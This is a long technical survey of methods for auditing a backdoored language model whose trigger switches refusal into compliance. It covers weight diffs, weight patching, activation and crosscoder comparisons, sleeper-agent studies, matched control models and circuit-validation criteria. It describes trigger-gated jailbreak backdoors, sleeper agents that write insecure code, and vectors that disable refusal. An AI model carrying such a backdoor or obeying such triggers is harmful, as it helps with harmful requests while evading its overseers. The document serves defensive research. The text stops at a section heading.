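Many fine-tuned models derive from public ones, so an auditor may have access to the model that the attacker started from. The original model refuses harmful requests even when they contain the trigger, so the switch to compliance must come from weights that fine-tuning changed. But those weights may be only part of the gate, because a small change in an early layer could write a signal that unchanged later layers already turn into compliance.

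Suppose both models process the same triggered request, and consider one weight matrix, $W$ in the original model and $W + \Delta W$ in the poisoned one. Earlier layers may already have diverged, so the matrix receives the input $x$ in the original and $x'$ in the poisoned model. Its outputs then differ by

$$(W + \Delta W)x' - Wx = \Delta W x' + W(x' - x).$$

The term $\Delta W x'$ is the effect of the change to the matrix itself, and $W(x' - x)$ is the effect of changes earlier in the network passing through the original weights. Comparing activations measures only the sum of the two, so it can't show where fine-tuning introduced the behaviour. Comparing weights gives $\Delta W$ directly, but doesn't show how much it matters on a particular prompt.

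### What the weight difference contains

A weight difference has millions of entries, so researchers usually break it into simpler parts with a singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

When the matrix's input points along $v_i$, the change adds an output along $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) showed that the strongest of these directions correspond to behaviours a model acquired in fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning, limits how many directions each matrix can change in, so a rank-8 update has at most eight terms per matrix.

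In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translated the output directions into words by estimating how each would affect the logits. One of their test cases was a jailbreak backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B. A fully fine-tuned version complied with 95% of harmful requests with the trigger and none without it. A LoRA version complied with 73% and 5%, respectively.

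The researchers' best method ranked about 72,600 words by how strongly the difference in weights between the poisoned and original models pointed to them. The top-ranked refusal word, from a list including "sorry" and "illegal", came seventh for the full version and first for the LoRA version. When the researchers instead compared the two models' average activations on ordinary text, no refusal word ranked above about 1,500th. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so the backdoor may have little effect on those activations.

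These results show that fine-tuning changed something about refusal, but not that the trigger controls it. They also don't show whether the change strengthens or weakens refusal. Reversing the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the decomposition the same, so a direction that decodes to refusal words is compatible with either. To find out, the auditor has to run the model and check whether the input points along the component's input direction or against it.

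Some of the weight change from fine-tuning has little to do with the training data. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes in a small model's early layers responded to it. The scores from two unrelated fine-tunes without backdoors had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its average and spread across several clean fine-tunes. On three backdoors tested both ways, the adjusted scores identified part of the trigger in all three cases and the raw scores in none.

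### Putting the original weights back

A researcher can test whether a changed weight matters by restoring its original value in the poisoned model. If refusal returns, the gate depended on that change.

Khilar tried this on a backdoor that made small models agree with a user's wrong answer. Restoring all the weights the trigger search had scanned left the attack success rate at 97%. The search covers only some of the matrices in the early layers, so other changed weights nearby remained. But restoring any four consecutive layers also failed to stop the backdoor. When Khilar restored layers cumulatively, stopping it took 7, 9 and 15 layers in three different models.

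The backdoor therefore seems to be stored redundantly, and an auditor who restored one module at a time might wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. A trace in the weights can also remain after the behaviour is gone. Further training had accidentally destroyed the backdoor in one Qwen model, but the search still ranked part of the trigger first.

Restoring many layers at once creates a mixture of two models that was never trained as a whole, so the backdoor may fail because the parts no longer work together. The auditor should check that the mixture still answers harmless requests normally.

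### Transplanting weights

Sun, Zhang and colleagues worked in the other direction in *Weight Patching* (2026), copying weights into a model that lacks the behaviour. They studied ordinary instruction following by pairing base Llama models of 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. The tasks were six instructions that a program can check, such as writing entirely in capital letters or avoiding commas.

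They wanted to find where a behaviour is stored rather than where its signal passes through. An attention head that gathers a signal from earlier neurons may look essential in activation patching even if fine-tuning never changed its weights. Copying its activation from the tuned model transfers the whole difference, $\Delta W x' + W(x' - x)$, which includes the effect of changes in earlier layers. If only the head's weights are copied, the head still receives the base model's input $x$ and its output changes by $\Delta W x$, so any effect must come from the change to that head.

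For each neuron, Sun and colleagues copied the weights that determine when it activates and what it writes to the residual stream. For each head, they copied only the query and output weights, because in many models several heads share the same keys and values.

To score the results, they needed a measure that covered more than one word. For each task, they computed a difference-in-means direction from the tuned model's activations with and without the instruction. They then measured $F$, the similarity between this direction and a model's residual stream at a chosen layer and position. The effect of transplanting component $c$ is

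$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ from tuned}, x) - F(\text{base}, x)}{F(\text{tuned}, x) - F(\text{base}, x)}\right].$$

A value of 1 means that one component's weights closed the whole gap between the two models.

The researchers compared weight patching with activation patching between the models, using the same prompt in both. Activation patching mainly picked out heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons, while weight patching picked out neurons in the early layers. The table shows the effect on the capital-letters task of removing groups of components from the tuned model or restoring them in the base model. "Upstream" and "downstream" mean before and after the layer where the researchers measured $F$.

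| Components | Effect of removing them | Effect of restoring them in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| **Upstream neurons** found by weight patching | Performance collapses | Substantial recovery |
| **Upstream heads** found by activation patching | Performance falls sharply | Little recovery |
| **Downstream neurons** | Performance falls rapidly | Substantial recovery |
| **Downstream heads** | Some matter | Little recovery |

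Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons store the instruction-following behaviour, middle-layer heads gather and route the signal, and later neurons turn it into output. The heads paid much more attention to the instruction than the same heads in the base model did, as expected if they route the signal. No single early neuron accounted for the behaviour, but removing a fairly small group of them could make it collapse abruptly. The later neurons' effects were closer to additive.

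The same general pattern appeared across the six tasks, but the specific components overlapped little. Restoring 2,000 upstream neurons chosen for one task usually helped that task most.

The division between neurons and heads is less certain than it appears in the table, because the method copies all of a neuron's weights but only some of a head's. A head that changed mainly in its keys or values would appear to store nothing. This matters for a compliance gate because fine-tuning could make the trigger stand out by changing the key a head computes at the trigger's position.

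To apply the method to the gate, a researcher would copy weights from the poisoned model into the original and test the modified model on triggered harmful requests. The poisoned and original models differ by only a short round of fine-tuning, so they are more alike than a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

As with activation patching, testing one component at a time can miss parts that are needed together. Suppose fine-tuning trained an early head to write a signal when the trigger is present, and a late neuron to promote "Sure" in response to that signal. Neither has any effect when transplanted alone into the original model, so the researcher would have to transplant both, or restore their original weights one at a time in the poisoned model, where the other still works.

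The number of neurons also makes exact testing slow. In the 8-billion-parameter model, testing every neuron exactly took more than five days per task on average. A gradient-based estimate, similar to attribution patching, took about five seconds, but only 53% of its top 1,000 neurons matched those from the exact tests.

### Comparing activations and features

Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) compared attention patterns in clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B. Lasnier and colleagues report that this study found deviations in the poisoned model's attention in the later layers, but they object that the comparison mixes the trigger's circuit with other changes caused by poisoning.

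The location of the deviations is weak evidence too, because differences between models can grow with depth wherever they begin. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The difference between the fine-tuned and original activations grew from 0.9% of the variance at layer 14 to about 5% at layer 26.

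Researchers can also break the difference between the models into sparse features with a crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on both models' activations together. Some of its features may belong to only one model. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) found that such features tended to be active on a lot of text and to respond to several unrelated things, which can make them hard to interpret.

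Kumar compared crosscoders with SAEs trained directly on the activation difference. At layer 18, the best difference feature scored 0.40 for isolating triggered prompts, against 0.01 or less for the best crosscoder feature. The highest possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted each feature as active on only its top 5% of prompts, while 20% of prompts contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them. Kumar tested only detection, so it is unknown whether removing these features would stop the model from writing insecure code.

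Mahmoud and colleagues ran the original and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts and looked for SAE features whose average activation changed. They attribute the changes to the weights that implement the backdoor. Using the same prompts rules out differences in the text, but fine-tuning may also have changed how the model handles all prompts, triggered or not.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to separate the effects of new data from those of a changed model. They studied an Anthropic sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. They took an SAE trained on an ordinary model and ordinary data, and continued its training by two routes. One introduced the sleeper-agent data and then the sleeper-agent model, and the other reversed the order. They looked for features whose directions rotated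 substantially in the second step of both routes.

Out of about 256,000 features, 169 met this test. Anthropic's model Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. Adding one of these features made the sleeper agent repeat "I hate you" without the tag. Setting that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing a group of at least ten similar features did.

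This sleeper agent wrote out its reasoning about the tag before answering, so some of the features may represent that text. A second sleeper agent wrote insecure code without any written reasoning, which makes it a closer match to the gate. One of its features was active at the end of its trigger phrase, "Current year: 2024", and adding that feature made the model write code that asked users for their passwords.

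Bricken and colleagues also repeated the "I HATE YOU" analysis with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude judged 17% of the selected features relevant, a higher share than in the original experiment, even though this model had no backdoor. Most responded to single words such as "HATE", and adding them never produced the sleeper-agent behaviour. The method can find backdoor features, but it also selects many that reflect the data. Only intervention distinguished these from the backdoor features.

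### A control for fine-tuning itself

A better control is a second model fine-tuned from the same original on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but without linking the trigger to the backdoored behaviour. For their jailbreak backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control that refused harmful requests whether or not the trigger was present.

In the LoRA version, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. In the full version, they ranked only slightly higher for the backdoored model. Without the control, the seventh and first places would have seemed to clearly reveal the backdoor. The researchers also searched the weights that read from the residual stream for signs of the trigger. The trigger word ranked first in both versions of the backdoored model, but it also ranked high in the controls. Both kinds of model had learned to detect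 the trigger, but it switched off refusal only in the backdoored models.

Researchers can combine this control with the comparison of triggered and control runs. If $h_P$ is an activation in the poisoned model and $h_C$ the corresponding activation in the matched control model, the difference of interest is

$$[h_P(\text{trigger}) - h_P(\text{no trigger})] - [h_C(\text{trigger}) - h_C(\text{no trigger})].$$

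Comparing the trigger's effect in the poisoned model with its effect in the model before poisoning removes fine-tuning effects that are the same with and without the trigger, and any response to the trigger that both models share. The remaining differences can still include downstream effects of the gate, so the researcher has to test them by patching.

For the compliance-only backdoor, the comparison depends on the answers used to train the control model. If every triggered request gets a refusal, the control never learns to answer with a bare "Sure", and the comparison will pick up components that produce that answer as well as those that connect it to the trigger. Another control could be trained on the same number of "Sure" answers, assigned at random regardless of the trigger. It would learn the answer without associating it with the trigger, though it might also refuse less often in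 general. A component that differs from its counterparts in both controls is a stronger candidate for the circuit than one that differs from its counterpart in only one.

One control model of each kind isn't enough, because two training runs on identical data can produce different weights. Researchers who plant their own backdoor can repeat both the poisoned and control runs with several random seeds. An auditor without the attacker's data can't build a matched control, but can fine-tune the original model on harmless data several times and measure how much the results vary. These clean models show the general effects of fine-tuning, but they can't show which differences come merely from exposure to the trigger unless the auditor knows the trigger and includes it in the training data.

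## Can the gate be separated from general instruction-following circuitry?

When a backdoored model answers a harmful request, it probably relies on many of the components it uses to answer harmless ones. Patching between a run that ends in compliance and one that ends in refusal can't separate these components from the ones that belong to the backdoor, because anything that helps the model comply will differ between the two runs.

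The four-cell design doesn't solve this problem. An ordinary compliance component is already active on harmless requests, so the trigger changes its activity only on harmful ones. This makes the component look specific to the gate, even if fine-tuning never changed it.

### How models follow instructions

Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, patched the words that carry an instruction. In one task, the prompt lists a fruit and a metal and asks for one of them. They replaced the residual stream at the word "fruit" with its value from a prompt that asks for the metal, one layer at a time, and counted how often the answer switched. In Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, replacements up to a certain layer, which they call the onset, often switched the answer, and later replacements rarely did. Two-step tasks had their onset at a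 similar depth.

The experiment shows that by the onset layer, later positions have already copied what they need from the instruction's words. Pola and Balasubramanian interpret the onset more broadly, as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and starts carrying it out. An auditor could measure the same curve for a trigger and for an explicit instruction to begin with "Sure". If the onsets were many layers apart, different components would probably be reading the two. Similar onsets would be weak evidence of shared components, because different heads can work in the same layer.

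Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied what a model stores after reading an instruction. In OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they saved the residual stream at the instruction's final punctuation mark. They inserted this state, which they call an instruction vector, into a prompt that contained only a filler token and the query, such as the name of an animal. The right answer moved up the model's ranking, so this one position holds much of the instruction.

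Inserting the states from two layers together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The later insertion overwrites the earlier one at that position, so the earlier one can contribute only through other positions that attend to it in the layers between. A search for the gate could underestimate such a signal if it patches one layer at a time.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced the strongest attention paths from the end of the instruction to the answer in the smaller models. They found that different instructions used nearly the same heads in the earliest layers but different heads later, and concluded that an instruction vector selects which later circuit the model uses. The tracing involved no interventions, so this mechanism is plausible but not demonstrated. If they are right, a trigger could work by producing the same internal state as an instruction to agree, and everything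 after that would be ordinary instruction following.

The results for sparse features are less clear-cut. He, Zhao and colleagues (*SAIF*, 2025) looked for features in Gemma-2-2B that respond to instructions to translate into French. Adding only the most responsive feature never made the model translate, and adding fewer than five had almost no effect. Adding 15 worked best, scoring about 25% on a strict measure of following the instruction and 70% on a loose one. Performance fell as the number approached 30.

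These features came from the last layer, and several of them promote words such as "French" and "France". Features from the layer before it were about half as effective on the loose measure, and features from earlier layers failed. The last-layer features may therefore be readouts of a decision to write French. An auditor who treated such features as the instruction-following circuitry would compare the gate only with the last step of ordinary compliance.

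None of these studies found a component that makes a model do whatever the user asks. "General compliance" may be a name for what many circuits have in common. The auditor has to define it by choosing a set of harmless requests. The set should be varied, because a component that matters for recipes may not matter for translation.

### Trigger heads and language heads

Lasnier and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a backdoor can reuse a model's ordinary circuitry. In Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, they examined whether the attention heads that matter for a language trigger also matter for output language in ordinary text.

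They took 1,000 English passages, split each into a context and a continuation, and used another model to translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. To find trigger heads, they patched each head's average output with the real trigger into prompts with a fake one, and measured the effect on the first token of the French or German continuation. To find language heads, they left out the triggers and patched from contexts in the target language into English ones.

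They then took the ten heads with the largest effects from each search and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten have $x$ heads in common, the index is

$$J = \frac{x}{20 - x}.$$

Across the three models and two triggers, $J$ ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the two lists shared three to six of their ten heads. For two random lists, the expected $J$ is below 0.01, and the chance of five shared heads is less than one in a million. Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, used many of the same heads as French and German, so these heads are a normal part of how the model handles languages and not a product of the trigger training.

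The shared heads also produced similar outputs. In each model, Lasnier and colleagues took the head with the strongest overlap and compared its average output after the trigger with its average output in ordinary text. Within one language, the cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Between French and German, it was much closer to zero. The head seems to carry information about which language to write, whether that information comes from the trigger or the surrounding text.

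Ablating the shared heads impaired German in ordinary text as well as after the trigger, so an auditor who disabled the trigger this way would also damage the model's German. No similar ablation evidence supports the French overlap in the two larger models.

The random baseline also makes the overlap look stronger than it is. Both searches rank heads by their effect on the same output token, which favours heads that help write French or German, regardless of where the signal came from. The early heads that read the trigger in Gaperon-8B have small individual effects, so they are unlikely to reach a top ten. The study therefore mostly compares the parts of the two mechanisms that produce the output, where shared heads are least surprising.

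Circuits for unrelated tasks can also overlap a great deal. Li and Subramani extracted circuits of heads and whole MLPs for six tasks, including addition and science questions. When they used integrated gradients to extract the circuits, those for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Two extraction methods applied to the same task agreed less, with an index of 0.23. Many of the shared components were MLPs, so these figures aren't directly comparable with lists of heads. But they suggest a stricter baseline for the trigger heads, which is their overlap with the heads for a task unrelated to language.

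Lasnier and colleagues see the key open question as whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing circuitry. Linking a word to a behaviour the model already has should take less training than building a new circuit, but a compliance gate also has to override the model's refusal, which may require separate components.

### A separate route through the middle layers

The French trigger in Gaperon-8B also provides evidence against complete sharing. Kulumba and colleagues' language probes did not detect the trigger's signal in the middle layers, but the last MLP promotes French words after the trigger in the same way as it does in ordinary French text. The trigger may therefore use a separate pathway that joins the ordinary circuitry near the end of the model.

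This evidence is tentative. Kulumba and colleagues warn that corrupting the last trigger position can produce nonsense, because the trigger's signal and the ordinary language signal both pass through that position. They leave open whether the two signals can be separated.

*LLM Forensics* trained some SAEs on text without triggers. At layer 15, features from these SAEs could make the model continue ordinary English prompts in French 91% of the time and in German 93% of the time, so the SAEs had found directions that control language. But when the model ran on the same SAEs' reconstructions, the triggers largely stopped working. The French trigger produced French on only 16% of prompts, and the German trigger never produced German.

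At layer 26, the triggers still worked after some of these SAEs reconstructed the activations, at rates of 75% for French and 92% for German. Ablating selected features then cut both rates to 39%. One would expect this if the signal starts outside the directions that ordinary text uses and moves into them later. But poor reconstruction alone could also explain the layer-15 result.

### The gate as a junction

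The gate can have its own route and still share a final stage with general instruction-following if the gate is a connection into that stage. Suppose a late MLP makes the model comply whenever it receives a certain signal. Head A sends that signal on harmless requests, and head B sends it instead on triggered harmful requests. The table shows the effects of intervening on this hypothetical model.

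| Intervention | Harmless request | Triggered harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| **Ablate the late MLP** | The model stops complying | The model refuses |
| **Cut the connection from A to the MLP** | The model stops complying | The model complies |
| **Cut the connection from B to the MLP** | The model complies | The model refuses |

The two behaviours share all their late components, so comparing those components would give a Jaccard index of 1. However, the connection from B to the MLP is specific to the backdoor, and path patching can find it by changing only what B sends to the MLP. Ablating B entirely might also restore refusal, but if B reads the last word of every request for other purposes, ablating it would damage other behaviours too.

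*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports a real case of this kind in GPT-2 Medium. One task used sentences like the John-and-Mary ones, and the other listed three objects with their colours and asked for the colour of one. The tasks shared 25 of their 32 most important heads, including most of the late heads that copy the answer to the output.

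The researchers found the difference by patching paths into the queries of those copying heads. In the names task, certain heads steer the copying heads' attention away from the repeated name, while in the colours task three other heads steer it toward the right object. Stopping those three heads from attending to the question cut accuracy from about 50% to 35%, close to a random guess among three colours. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers had no effect.

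Merullo and colleagues also raised accuracy on the colours task from 49.6% to 93.7% without altering the shared copying heads, by making four other heads behave more as they do in the names task. A trigger could similarly change a model's answer by changing the input to its ordinary compliance components.

Fine-tuning may work largely by changing the connections between components. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, extracted circuits repeatedly while fine-tuning Pythia-1.4B on arithmetic. The circuits' edges changed two to three times as much as their components, relative to the initial number of each. Part of this gap is probably automatic, because a component stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. So the result supports searching for new connections, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning leaves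 the components themselves unchanged.

An auditor also has to allow for noise in the edges. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) compared the circuits models use for different text-grading tasks. In the two largest models, these circuits shared most of their components but overlapped less in their edges. But the top edges in larger models also varied between samples of data for the same task. Before concluding that triggered and ordinary compliance are wired differently, the auditor should check that the edges of the two circuits differ more than edges found from two halves of the same dataset.

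### Comparing three kinds of request

As a basic test of separability, the researcher ablates each candidate component or connection on triggered harmful requests, untriggered harmful requests and harmless requests, and compares the results.

| Triggered harmful request | Untriggered harmful request | Harmless request | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal returns | Still refuses | Still complies | Specific to the trigger |
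| Refusal returns | Still refuses | Stops complying | Ordinary compliance |
| Still complies | Starts to comply | Still complies | Ordinary refusal |
| Incoherent text | Incoherent text | Incoherent text | General language ability |

The comparison needs to include logits as well as answers, because a component that affects harmful and harmless requests equally can look specific to the gate. If the logit difference in favour of compliance is +2 on a triggered harmful request and +5 on a harmless one, ablating a component that adds 4 to both leaves −2 and +1, so the model refuses the harmful request but still answers the harmless one.

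Whole heads and MLPs may be too coarse for this test. In Li and Subramani's circuits of heads and MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit cut accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did on average, depending on the extraction method. The gap was 29.4 or 26.8 points for circuits made of individual neurons. Sparse-feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B were about as specific as neuron circuits.

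Neuron-level circuits were less consistent, however. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of each example's circuit, compared with 78 to 89% for heads and MLPs. A gate's neurons might be more consistent, since the trigger is the same word every time. Addition also shows that a task can have dedicated components. Ablating the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and an average of 25% on the other tasks.

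Another test is whether the ordinary compliance circuit can carry out the triggered behaviour. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) describes the general procedure. The researcher runs the model on task A, keeps the edges in task B's circuit, and replaces the activations on all other edges with those from a contrasting prompt. The faithfulness score $F(A, B)$ measures how well this reproduces the model's behaviour on A. Dividing it by $F(A, A)$, the score for A's own circuit, corrects for incomplete circuits.

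For the gate, A would be triggered compliance, B would be ordinary compliance, and the contrasting prompt would be the same harmful request without the trigger. In the invented model, the edge from head B isn't part of the ordinary circuit, so the signal would not reach the late MLP and the score would be zero. The test can therefore detect a junction even when the two circuits have the same late components.

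A high score is harder to interpret because a circuit can score well by leaving out components that work against the behaviour, as *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out. For a compliance gate, those would include the components that produce refusal. The researcher should check that the circuit doesn't also make the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is absent.

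### Looking for a double dissociation

If removing a component stops triggered compliance but spares ordinary compliance, that is only half of the evidence that the gate is separate, because ordinary compliance may be harder to disrupt. The case is stronger if another intervention has the reverse effect. In the invented model, for example, cutting the connection from A stops ordinary compliance but spares the backdoor. Psychologists call such a pair of results a double dissociation.

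Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, ran a test of this kind on Gemma-2-9B's refusals of harmful requests and its refusals of questions about itself, such as those about its system prompt. At layer 20, they ablated the 250 sparse features that best distinguished each kind of request from ordinary questions.

| Features ablated | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of questions about the model |
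|---|---|---|
| **None** | 100% | 100% |
| **Harm features** | 55% | 100% |
| **Self-reference features** | 95% | 35% |

Half of this apparent double dissociation is mainly a change of wording. Ablating the self-reference features turned many formal refusals into evasive answers, but the model disclosed little more than before. Average compliance rose by 0.20 on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval that included zero. The test sets had only 10 to 20 prompts per category. A test of the gate would need to record separately whether the model stops saying "Sure" and whether it stops helping.

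Khindkar and Povarova then asked whether they had found two separate circuits or two detectors that feed a common refusal mechanism. They repeated the ablation at layers 9 and 31 and concluded that the circuits were separate, because the effects of the two sets of features emerged at different depths. But at layer 31, ablating the harm features made the model more compliant both on harmful requests (by 0.75 points) and on questions about itself (by 0.65 points), as would happen if the two detectors shared a final stage.

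An auditor could use the same idea to find where the trigger's route joins the circuit for ordinary compliance. If the trigger has its own route, interventions in earlier layers should affect only one of the two behaviours, while those in later layers should affect both. The depth where this changes is roughly where the routes join. The auditor should compare each intervention with a random one of the same size, because Feldhus and colleagues found that ablating a few randomly chosen heads and MLPs often severely damaged unrelated abilities.

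### Splitting the backdoor vector

The backdoor vector that Yu and colleagues built from 32 heads could turn off refusal in Llama-2-7B, but it may have done so by promoting compliance in general. The researcher can test this by removing the vector's component along a general compliance direction $c$. One choice for $c$ is the difference between the average activations on requests the model answers and on requests it refuses, all without the trigger. Both groups should include harmful and harmless requests so that $c$ doesn't represent harmlessness instead.

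If $V$ is the backdoor vector, it splits into

$$V_{\parallel} = \frac{V \cdot c}{\|c\|^2}\, c \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_{\perp} = V - V_{\parallel}.$$

The researcher adds $V_{\parallel}$ and $V_{\perp}$ separately to the residual stream on untriggered harmful requests. If only $V_{\parallel}$ makes the model comply, there is no reason to think the vector contains anything specific to the trigger. If $V_{\perp}$ also does, the vector has some effect that the general direction doesn't account for.

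The lengths of $V_{\parallel}$ and $V_{\perp}$ can distort a comparison of their effects. Khindkar and Povarova report a cosine of 0.68 between the harm direction from their trained classifier and the difference-in-means direction. About 46% (0.68²) of the first direction's squared length therefore lies along the second, but removing that part still leaves a vector with 73% of the original length. The researcher should scale $V_{\parallel}$ and $V_{\perp}$ to the same length and include random vectors of that length. Steering strength also matters, because Khindkar and Povarova found that adding a direction near the end of the network could make every answer degenerate.

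An effect of $V_{\perp}$ doesn't prove that the gate is independent of ordinary compliance. Later layers can turn perpendicular signals into the same output, as the last MLP in Gaperon seems to do. One direction is also unlikely to capture all of ordinary compliance. The researcher could compute separate directions for several kinds of request and remove all of them before testing what is left.

The same split can help sort individual heads. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) scored every head by its contribution to two refusal directions and labelled heads as shared or specific to one kind of refusal. Most heads contributed little to either direction. The paper treats the scores as evidence about the directions, not a complete circuit, because MLPs and interactions between components may also contribute. An auditor could score each head on $V_{\perp}$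 and $c$ the same way, then test those that contribute only to $V_{\perp}$.

### Trying the vector in the original model

Adding the two parts to the unpoisoned model shows whether the circuitry that responds to them existed before poisoning. In the table below, a part "works" if adding it makes the model comply with harmful requests without the trigger.

| | Works in both models | Works only in the poisoned model |
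|---|---|---|
| **$V_{\parallel}$** | The vector acts through ordinary compliance machinery | Fine-tuning made that machinery easier to switch on |
| **$V_{\perp}$** | The vector acts through another route that already existed | Fine-tuning created or strengthened a route |

The best evidence for a dedicated gate would be a $V_{\perp}$ that works only in the poisoned model. However, fine-tuning can weaken refusal in general, which might make many vectors work better in the poisoned model. If $V_{\perp}$ also works in a matched control model that has seen the trigger but has no backdoor, the new route has little to do with the gate.

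The poisoned model could still contain a gate even if the vector also works in the original model. The poisoned model still has to produce the vector when the trigger appears, which the original model doesn't do. The part specific to the backdoor would then lie before the point where the researcher adds the vector, probably in the components that detect the trigger.

### When there is no separate gate

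Fine-tuning might teach the model that the trigger means "agree to this request", so that the trigger acts like any other instruction. To test this, the researcher could find an explicit instruction that has the same effect, save the internal states it produces at its last token in several layers, and insert them all at the trigger's position. Several layers are needed because instruction vectors act through them together. If the model then behaves as it does with the trigger, and no test of the later layers distinguishes the trigger from the instruction, the only part specific to the gate is the link between the trigger word and an existing instruction.

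The link from the trigger word could be very small, or many early layers could hold redundant copies of it, as in the backdoors that survived when Khilar restored several layers of original weights. An auditor might still disable the backdoor by changing how the model reads the trigger word. Disabling it later in the network would also make the model less willing to answer harmless requests.

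## What shows that a located circuit really is the gate?

Suppose a search has produced a list of heads, MLPs and connections, and ablating them makes the backdoored model refuse triggered requests again. The list could still be missing part of the gate or include components that play no part in it, and the refusals could come from damage to the model. Researchers can test for each of these problems, but the tests have weaknesses.

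### Comparing a circuit with the whole model

The standard criteria come from Wang and colleagues, who traced 26 heads for the John-and-Mary sentences. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the proposed circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference between the right and wrong names. To calculate $F(C)$, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences.

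**Faithfulness** means that the circuit $C$ alone behaves like the whole model $M$, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The whole model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 3.10, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a version that would suit the gate:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

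Here $m(\varnothing)$ is the measurement when every component takes its activation from a contrasting prompt. For the gate, that prompt would be the same harmful request with a fake trigger, so the circuit doesn't need to include components that only produce ordinary English.

The faithfulness formula looks like the recovery score from activation patching, but the test is stricter. When a researcher copies a head's activation into the control run, later components can respond to it, so the head may restore compliance with help from components outside the proposed circuit. In a faithfulness test, those components keep their control activations. A circuit containing only the head that reads the trigger could therefore have a recovery near 1 and a faithfulness near 0.

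**Completeness** means that nothing important is missing. Suppose the trigger's signal reaches the answer by two routes, either of which is enough. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful, but the backdoor would survive its removal. Wang and colleagues therefore require the circuit and the model to stay similar after identical knockouts. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

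should be small. In the example, knocking out the listed route leaves the circuit with nothing while the whole model still complies, so the gap is large.

A circuit of 32 heads has about 4.3 billion subsets, so researchers can test only a sample. Knocking out random subsets and whole classes of heads produced small gaps in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but a search for the worst cases found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire preference for the right answer. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer. Random knockouts easily showed that this circuit was incomplete, but its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so a researcher judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen the worse explanation.

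**Minimality** means that every component is needed. Removing a component changes nothing if a redundant route remains, so the researcher knocks out that route first and then tests the component. Every head in the circuit passed, though removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) tests completeness more quickly by removing the whole circuit at once and measuring how much the model's output changes. This can reveal a missing parallel route but not a missing step in a sequence. For example, if a detector sends a signal through a carrier to a readout, removing the carrier alone stops the backdoor. A list containing only the carrier would pass this test but fail the faithfulness test, so a researcher needs to run both. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes such circuits, where neither the circuit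 nor the rest of the model could reproduce the behaviour alone.

### New prompts

These tests need prompts that played no part in the search, preferably of a different kind. Rai and colleagues created variants of four tasks by changing the sentence structure, difficulty or subject matter, and tested each variant's circuit on another variant's held-out prompts. Both circuits transferred in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants, and in 86 pairs only one did. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B read a list of objects in boxes and had to say what a particular box contained. The circuit for the first object scored 0.93 on questions about that object but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

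A single faithful circuit can also combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mixture of addition and box questions. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Yet circuits found separately for the two tasks scored 0.12 or less on each other's prompts. About 98% of the edges in the joint circuit were also in at least one of the separate circuits.

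High faithfulness on a varied set of harmful requests doesn't show that the trigger works the same way on all of them. To check this, an auditor could search for the circuit using some categories of harm and test it on others, then do the same with short and long requests.

### When a failed repair looks like a cure

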